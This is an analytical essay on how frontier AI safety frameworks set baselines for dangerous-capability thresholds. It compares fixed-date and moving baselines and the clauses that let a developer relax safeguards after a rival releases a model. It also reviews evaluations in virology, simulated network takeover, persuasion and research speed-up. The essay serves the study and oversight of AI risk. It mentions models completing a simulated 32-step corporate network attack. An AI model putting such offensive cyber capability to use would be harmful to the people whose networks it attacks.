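OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model above certain capability thresholds also needed stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The table also covers Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025.

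| Framework | Danger | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Novices making known biological or chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster AI research | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Large-scale cyberattacks | "Existing bottlenecks", no year |
| Anthropic, 2024 | People with basic training making weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | People with basic training making known weapons | Nothing stated |
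| Anthropic, 2026 | Well-funded teams making novel weapons | Best AI models of 2023, as an example |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources causing severe harm | Additional expected harm, no year |
| Meta, 2025 | Catastrophic attacks | Existing tools and resources, no year |

The choice between 2021 and 2023 matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the 2021 baseline includes almost none of the kind of help being tested. Anthropic's 2024 wording left open whether a chatbot counted as an online resource. Its 2026 wording mentions AI models as part of a baseline only in a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons. That threshold concerns models that can replace a world-leading specialist whom a team would "otherwise" have to recruit, and the footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. For known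 weapons, Anthropic now considers whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but it doesn't specify a baseline.

Meta and OpenAI both focus on "net new" dangers, meaning those that attackers could not cause with existing tools. OpenAI adapted some of its criteria from Meta's framework, including this one, but it doesn't count frontier AI as an existing tool and gives tools from 2021 as an example. Without those additions, a danger would not count as net new if today's public AI models already made it possible. Meta's highest threshold also requires that a model would uniquely enable an attack, so two developers with equally capable models could each argue that theirs was not unique.

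A single framework can use both kinds of baseline. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, so this baseline moves when a model removes a bottleneck. In 2024, Anthropic measured capability against a 2023 baseline but judged its safeguards relative to "other available tools". Testers had to show that attackers could not consistently get information from the model that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with what they could do using those tools.

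OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, uses both fixed-date and moving baselines on one scale. Its first tier for biological and chemical weapons includes models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, but doesn't specify a year for the comparison. Its second tier repeats the 2021 baseline. Because search engines now give AI answers, a model could offer little advantage over a search today but a large one over the tools of 2021, and so fit both tiers.

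Baselines for AI research have changed as well. In 2024, Anthropic set its threshold at two years of progress in one year, measured against the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that effective training compute, which adjusts computation for better methods, grew 35-fold a year on average in that period. The threshold was therefore 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, growth in one year. The February 2026 version of its framework still referred to progress in 2018–2024 (Anthropic, 2026).

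Version 3.4 instead requires progress to be at least twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained pace it has observed without them. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI were only offsetting a slowdown, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

OpenAI may soon change its wording too. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to rate the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for documenting the safety of training runs as work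 in progress. The company was still using the High and Critical levels on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The 2021 baseline therefore appears to remain in force.

### The argument for a moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk that already exists from other tools and models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, used it to assess models whose weights anyone can download. They compared such models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. The argument has four steps:

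1. A release causes only the harm that would not have happened without it.
2. Attackers can already get some of the same help from search engines, textbooks and other models.
3. Blocking the release would leave that help in place.
4. Only the help beyond it should count against the release.

The second step is a factual claim, which researchers can test with a control group that has those other tools.

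The argument is convincing when the existing tool is a library book, because the book will stay in the library whatever a developer decides. Safeguards that block its contents would inconvenience legitimate researchers and barely slow an attacker.

The case for measuring marginal risk is weaker when the existing tools include other frontier models. Suppose two developers release equally capable models in the same week, and either model alone would double the risk of an attack. Each model adds no risk relative to a baseline that includes the other, so both developers can pass a marginal-risk test even though together they have doubled the risk.

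Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The argument depends heavily on whether those risks are unavoidable. One company cannot prevent a rival's release, but the companies could agree on limits, or a government could impose them.

### How small steps accumulate

Developers can also raise the risk by releasing one after another. Suppose a rule allows each release to add up to 5% to the risk left by the previous one. If every release adds the full 5%, the risk after n releases is 1.05^n times its starting level.

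| Releases | Risk (start = 1) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 2.08 | 5% | 108% |
| 20 | 2.65 | 5% | 165% |

Suppose each release may raise risk by up to 5% over the level just before it. If every release adds the full 5%, the risk after twenty releases is about 2.65 times the starting level, although no release has exceeded the limit. Four developers with five releases each would be enough to reach that total. Most of the rise comes from resetting the baseline rather than from compounding, since twenty additions of 5% of the original risk would still double it. If the baseline were fixed at the starting level, the second release would break the limit by bringing the total increase to 10.25%.

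In the example, nothing reduces the risk between releases. Better defences could offset some of the increase, but a rule that checks only the latest step would not show whether they had.

A moving baseline can also split a measurable effect into steps too small for a practical trial to detect. If novices succeed 5% of the time with the previous model, a 5% relative increase takes them to 5.25%. A trial would need roughly 120,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. It would need only about 190 per group to detect the whole rise over twenty such releases, from 5% to about 13%.

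In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended that developers not rely on existing models as the baseline when setting thresholds for intolerable risk. Their advice is sound because small increases in risk, each acceptable relative to the models that already exist, can add up to a large one. A limit on each increase would be safer if developers combined it with a limit on the total increase since a fixed date.

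Models with open weights raise a separate problem, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. Suppose a rival's hosted model already supplies 90% of the help that a new open model would give, so the open model seems to add only 10%. If the rival later withdraws its model or improves its safeguards, people can still get all of that help from the open one. The comparison was correct on the release date, but it does not describe the open model's effect over its lifetime. This objection is much weaker if the comparison model also has open weights, since that model will remain available too.

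### The difficulties of a fixed date

Researchers cannot recreate the conditions of 2021 in a trial because search engines have changed, people have published AI-written pages, and participants may have learned things from chatbots that they cannot forget. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that comparing a model with a 2023 baseline was hard in practice. It said the date was meant to clarify the threshold, so that the company could understand how much risk the current generation of models was creating.

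An approximate comparison can be useful if its likely error is known. The AI-free internet that Hong and colleagues' controls used in 2025 was probably at least as helpful as the internet of 2021, so a control group of this kind would tend to do better than one from 2021, and the trial would understate uplift over 2021. A large gain is therefore good evidence that a model has passed the threshold, but a small gain does not show that the model is below it.

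A fixed-date baseline also becomes less relevant to current threats over time. In 2026, an attacker can download models far more capable than anything available in 2021, so a new model might easily beat the 2021 baseline and still give that attacker nothing new. Eventually almost every new model will exceed the threshold, and it will no longer help a developer decide which models need the most protection.

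This is a good reason to add a current comparison, but not to discard the old one. The fixed-date comparison measures how much AI has added in total, and the current one measures what one more release would change. If 2021 becomes too remote, a developer can choose a later year and explain why. Outsiders can object to a published change of date more easily than to a baseline that moves whenever a rival releases something.

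Anthropic's version 3.4 uses both kinds of information. The company says its previous policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. It now argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each threat, and to acknowledge significant risks even when its own share is small. If industry-wide risk is high and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish:

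- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- the benefits of continuing
- its efforts to inform the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules make the total risk visible but don't set a limit on it.

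### Weaker safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI's framework has a fixed date for measuring capability but allows a moving baseline for safeguards. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and three conditions apply:

1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
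2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that attackers will use the least protected model, so strong safeguards elsewhere achieve less. This argument depends on how easily attackers can switch models. A rival's model may be closed to most customers, or attackers may already have built their tools around OpenAI's model.

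The third condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, but not by any set margin. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempted misuse and the rival's stop 20%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still meet that condition. The first condition, itself a test of added risk, has to prevent such a drop. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards to just above the weakest on the market.

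*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the clause but doubts that OpenAI would remain more protective than its rival. It still considers a public promise better than none, partly because the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

OpenAI also considers rival models outside this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The framework does not apply the three conditions to that routine judgement, so a comparison with rivals could influence a decision before OpenAI formally lowers its requirements.

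Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. The clause did not require Anthropic to remain more protective than the other developer.

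The 2026 policy also has commitments that can raise Anthropic's minimum standard in response to competitors' safeguards. If all competitors with models past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction and delay its own models until it can. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival's are poor.

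### Reference models in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lets them use another model as a baseline. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, its developer has lighter duties and can, for example, skip independent external evaluation.

The Code's comparison is stricter than OpenAI's rival-release clause because the reference model must have acceptable risks. The developer must also know enough about that model's design, capabilities and safeguards. Under the Code, developers are assumed to have this knowledge of their own models, but they would usually know too little about a rival's closed model to use it as the reference.

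The new model must not create materially different risks. It must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. Benchmark scores serve here to reduce further testing, so the result depends on whether the benchmarks cover the dangerous capability.

The Code allows developers to disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase risk. If each new model then became the reference for the next, these gains could accumulate like the 5% steps. Developers would see the total gain if they also compared each later model with the original reference.

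### Thresholds without numbers

A fixed baseline date settles what a developer compares a model with, but not how large a difference matters. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create a known threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them, which among 100,000 people with the relevant background would be ten people or all of them. It also objects that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without stating a level of assurance.

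Amazon's framework has the same difficulty with "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. Gupta and colleagues had to set their own cutoff, 10% of a measure's range, to test Amazon's model. On a scale from 0% to 100% success, that cutoff is ten percentage points. The new model in the opening example would fall short of it even when compared with the tools of 2021, because it raises novices' success rate by only seven points, although it makes them 4.5 times as likely to succeed.

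## Comparing models with experts in dangerous-capability tests

Trials with control groups are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers and outside evaluators often test the model alone and compare its score with an expert's. That comparison is direct when the model itself would do the damage. An AI agent can break into a company's network once a person starts it, so a skilled human intruder is a natural reference. Likewise, a chatbot that persuades voters can be compared with a skilled human persuader. In biology, a person still has to do the physical work, so the model's score is only a proxy for the help it could give.

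### From the model's score to a novice's actions

Suppose a model does as well as virologists on questions about failed experiments. Concluding that a novice with the model could work like a virologist requires five further assumptions:

- the questions cover the skills that the work depends on
- the novice notices each problem and describes it as clearly as the test does
- the model answers the novice instead of refusing
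- the novice can tell its good advice from its bad advice
- the novice has the equipment and manual skill to follow the advice

In a hypothetical test, a model solves 90% of the problems put to it, and a novice using it describes 60% of problems well enough and follows half of the advice correctly. The novice then gets past only 27% of the problems (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). The figure would be higher if the novice could try again after each failure.

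Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model. Without the model-alone group, nobody can tell whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers. They also define a synergy ratio:

synergy ratio = score of people with the model / the higher of the two scores when each works alone

In the trial of computer-based biology tasks, novices using models scored at most 70% of what the models scored alone on LAB-Bench (0.422 / 0.605).

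### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Virologists who answered questions matched to their own fields averaged about 22%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the virologists' average as 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images.

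Experts score so low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. If errors are independent, a virologist who judges 80% of statements correctly has a 21% chance (0.8^7) of getting a seven-statement question right. A model that judges 91% of statements correctly would have a 52% chance. An 11-point difference in judging statements therefore becomes a 31-point difference in the test score.

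Beam, Reflection AI's model, scored 52% on the text-only questions. The best of the 13 open models in the comparison, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. In separate pre-release tests, SecureBio found that one unreleased version scored higher than every other model it had tested.

An expert score applies only to the questions the experts answered, and models can beat experts on one troubleshooting test but fall below them on another. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports both outcomes. On 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, some with images, all the models tested beat the human average of 40%. On 108 short-answer questions about errors in laboratory protocols, the models scored below both the median of 19 scientists with PhDs (42%) and the scientists' consensus score (54%).

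The main objection to all these tests is that answering questions about an experiment differs from doing it. Reflection AI accepts this and notes that the virology test does not directly measure laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's results.

AI can help novices much more on a test than in the laboratory. In one trial, novices with AI scored above the virologists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. In a laboratory trial, AI did not measurably raise novices' completion of the core tasks, although that trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

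### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to network takeover. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder then reported two completions by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave higher numbers for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

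| Model | Full attacks completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, earlier report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Each version of Mythos Preview made ten attempts, so the rise from three completions to six could be luck. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, is better evidence of improvement, because the first version never completed it and the newer one did in three of ten attempts.

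A low completion rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker needs only one success. An attacker who makes five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, although on a real network the failures might alert the defenders.

The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. It has better data for its collection of shorter cyber tasks, where it timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. An estimate assumes that the expert succeeds, while timed attempts would also show how many give up. An estimate also doesn't show how much experts' times vary, and nobody can check whether 20 hours should have been 10 or 40.

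Errors in the human completion times affect some claims more than others. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. If every human time were double its true value, models would be about 4.7 months less advanced than they seemed, but the doubling time would not change. Errors only in the times for the longest tasks would change the doubling time too. Suppose the measured task length grows 16-fold, or four doublings, in 18.8 months. If the times for the longest tasks are double their true values and the others are right, the true growth is only 8-fold, and the doubling time is 6.3 months. The institute has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so it can't exclude such an error.

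The 20 hours are also for an easy target. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off alarms isn't penalized. The comparison is fair because humans and models would face the same conditions, but neither the human time nor the completion rate applies to a defended network. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

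### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions.

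| Human persuaders | Shift beyond the neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last lead comes from a separate analysis, in which AI had led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching.

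With only the neutral chat as a baseline, the result would have been that AI shifts opinions by about 13 points. A skilled debater would have produced 8.3 of those points, and a campaign deciding whether to replace its staff with AI needs that human comparison. A control group that received no message would be even less informative, because the comparison could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of having a conversation.

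The human comparison also suggests that AI's advantage comes from the amount of material it can supply. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.6 pence, which is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

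These experts were not working in their usual conditions. They typed to strangers and could not paste in prepared text, and canvassers may be more persuasive face to face. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over people was 1.5 points. The study supports the claim that AI beat every group of experts it faced in single text conversations.

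### A 52-fold speed-up and a doubling of progress

Anthropic has also tested models on making supplied code run faster. It reported a 52-fold speed-up on a task where a skilled human needs 4 to 8 hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. This result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, because it measures how fast code runs rather than how fast research advances.

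The 52-fold speed-up is measured against the starting code. If that code had been half as fast, the same finished program would have scored 104. The result also does not make the model 13 times as good as a person who achieves a 4-fold speed-up. A 4-fold speed-up is two doublings and a 52-fold one is about 5.7, so if each doubling took equal effort, a person would need about 11 to 23 hours to match the model. The real time is probably longer, because people usually find the easiest improvements first.

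Faster code is also only part of research. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI does 10% of the work 52 times as fast (s = 10%, k = 52), research speeds up by 11%. If it does 30% of the work that fast, research speeds up by 42%. Doubling the pace would require AI to do 51% of the work that fast. The rest of the work includes choosing a question, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. In the speed-up test, someone had already chosen the problem and supplied working code. The formula can underestimate the speed-up, since faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same computers.

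A lead on a benchmark may not carry over to everyday work. AI agents had already beaten experts on METR's two-hour research tasks when METR's early-2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down on their own projects. METR's later, less reliable estimates suggest that AI saves developers time.

The speed-up test is more useful as a negative check. A model that could not improve the supplied code at all would be unlikely to double the pace of research. Once models pass the human baseline, the test no longer gives that reassurance.

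### The asymmetry of error

A faulty comparison can exaggerate a danger or hide it.

| Fault | Claim that the model is highly capable | Claim that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison too weak | Too easy to support | Too hard to support |
| Expert bar too high | Too hard to support | Too easy to support |
| Model not tested at full ability | Too hard to support | Too easy to support |

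In the persuasion study, AI's lead over random members of the public was nearly twice its lead over elite debaters. The debaters or canvassers are therefore the right baseline for a claim that AI is better than professionals.

The same strict standard is dangerous when a developer uses it to clear every model that scores below experts. Novices without AI score about 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test and experts about 22%, so a model that scored 15% would fall short of the experts but know much more than the novices. The developer would clear this model without checking whether it helps novices. The novice score is the more relevant baseline for ruling out a danger.

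Whether a model outperforms experts can depend on which baseline is used, even when both baselines come from the same experts. A model that scored 48% on OpenAI's protocol questions would be above the median expert but below the consensus score.

### When the test gets too little out of the model

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and fine-tuning to get a model to show its full ability. Weak elicitation lowers the model's score, which has the same effect on a safety decision as raising the expert score it is compared with.

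A trivial formatting problem can make a scoring program treat a clear answer as missing. Reflection AI found that this happened when some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, so it removed the sign before marking.

Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related biology tests, but scored higher than the unreleased version on the questions they answered. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the others right has a raw score of 30%. On the pathogen test, where 31% beats the median expert, this would put it below the reference. Scoring only the answered questions helps, but those may be the easier ones. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio also had a "railfree" version of the model, which avoids most of this problem.

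A limit on computation can hide ability too. The AI Security Institute caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks with the cap but succeeded on every attempt without it. The cap makes sense for measuring a trend but not for showing that a model is safe.

Open-weight models need especially thorough elicitation, because users can keep improving the prompts and tools or train away refusals after release. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that such models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones. The true gap may be smaller, since the paper notes that its setup probably understated the open-weight models' capabilities slightly by including no special effort to improve their performance.

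### The cost of false alarms

Lower bars and stronger elicitation catch more dangerous models, but they also flag more safe ones. Legitimate researchers may then lose useful help, and developers may delay products for no benefit. A low bar can also stop distinguishing between models. On the pathogen test, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference.

Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous. A high bar flags two of these and one safe model, while a low bar flags all five and 40 safe ones. The low bar catches three more dangerous models but raises 39 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a dangerous model is more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

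The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. If a flag leads to a human trial instead of a ban, the harm may be little more than the cost of the trial, which is small compared with the damage from a biological catastrophe. But the developer would still have to choose safeguards for the months before the results arrived.

### Ruling a capability in or out

Outside researchers, including Vaccaro and colleagues, mostly want developers to accept more false alarms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds with a margin of safety and "good, not perfect" limits while data is scarce. These Berkeley researchers also warned against using existing models as the baseline.

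The AI Security Institute takes a completed attack as showing that a model can do it under the test conditions, but is more cautious about failures, which may have causes other than a lack of ability. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a test focused on industrial systems, the institute warned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at industrial attacks. The newer version completed the test three times, which supported that warning.

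Developers have assigned the burden of proof differently. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so. Amazon's test counted a danger as material only after significant gains on two kinds of uplift.

Reflection AI cleared Beam mainly by comparing it with other models. Beam beat the expert reference on all four biology knowledge tests, by 15 to 31 percentage points. The company still described its threat as "Limited", the lowest level of concern in its report, meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes the same two comparisons for a weaker model, which was roughly level with the experts and no better than other open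 models.

The comparison with other open models supports the claim that Beam adds little to what people can already download. Neither that comparison nor the expert comparisons rule out that Beam would help a novice who would otherwise work without AI.
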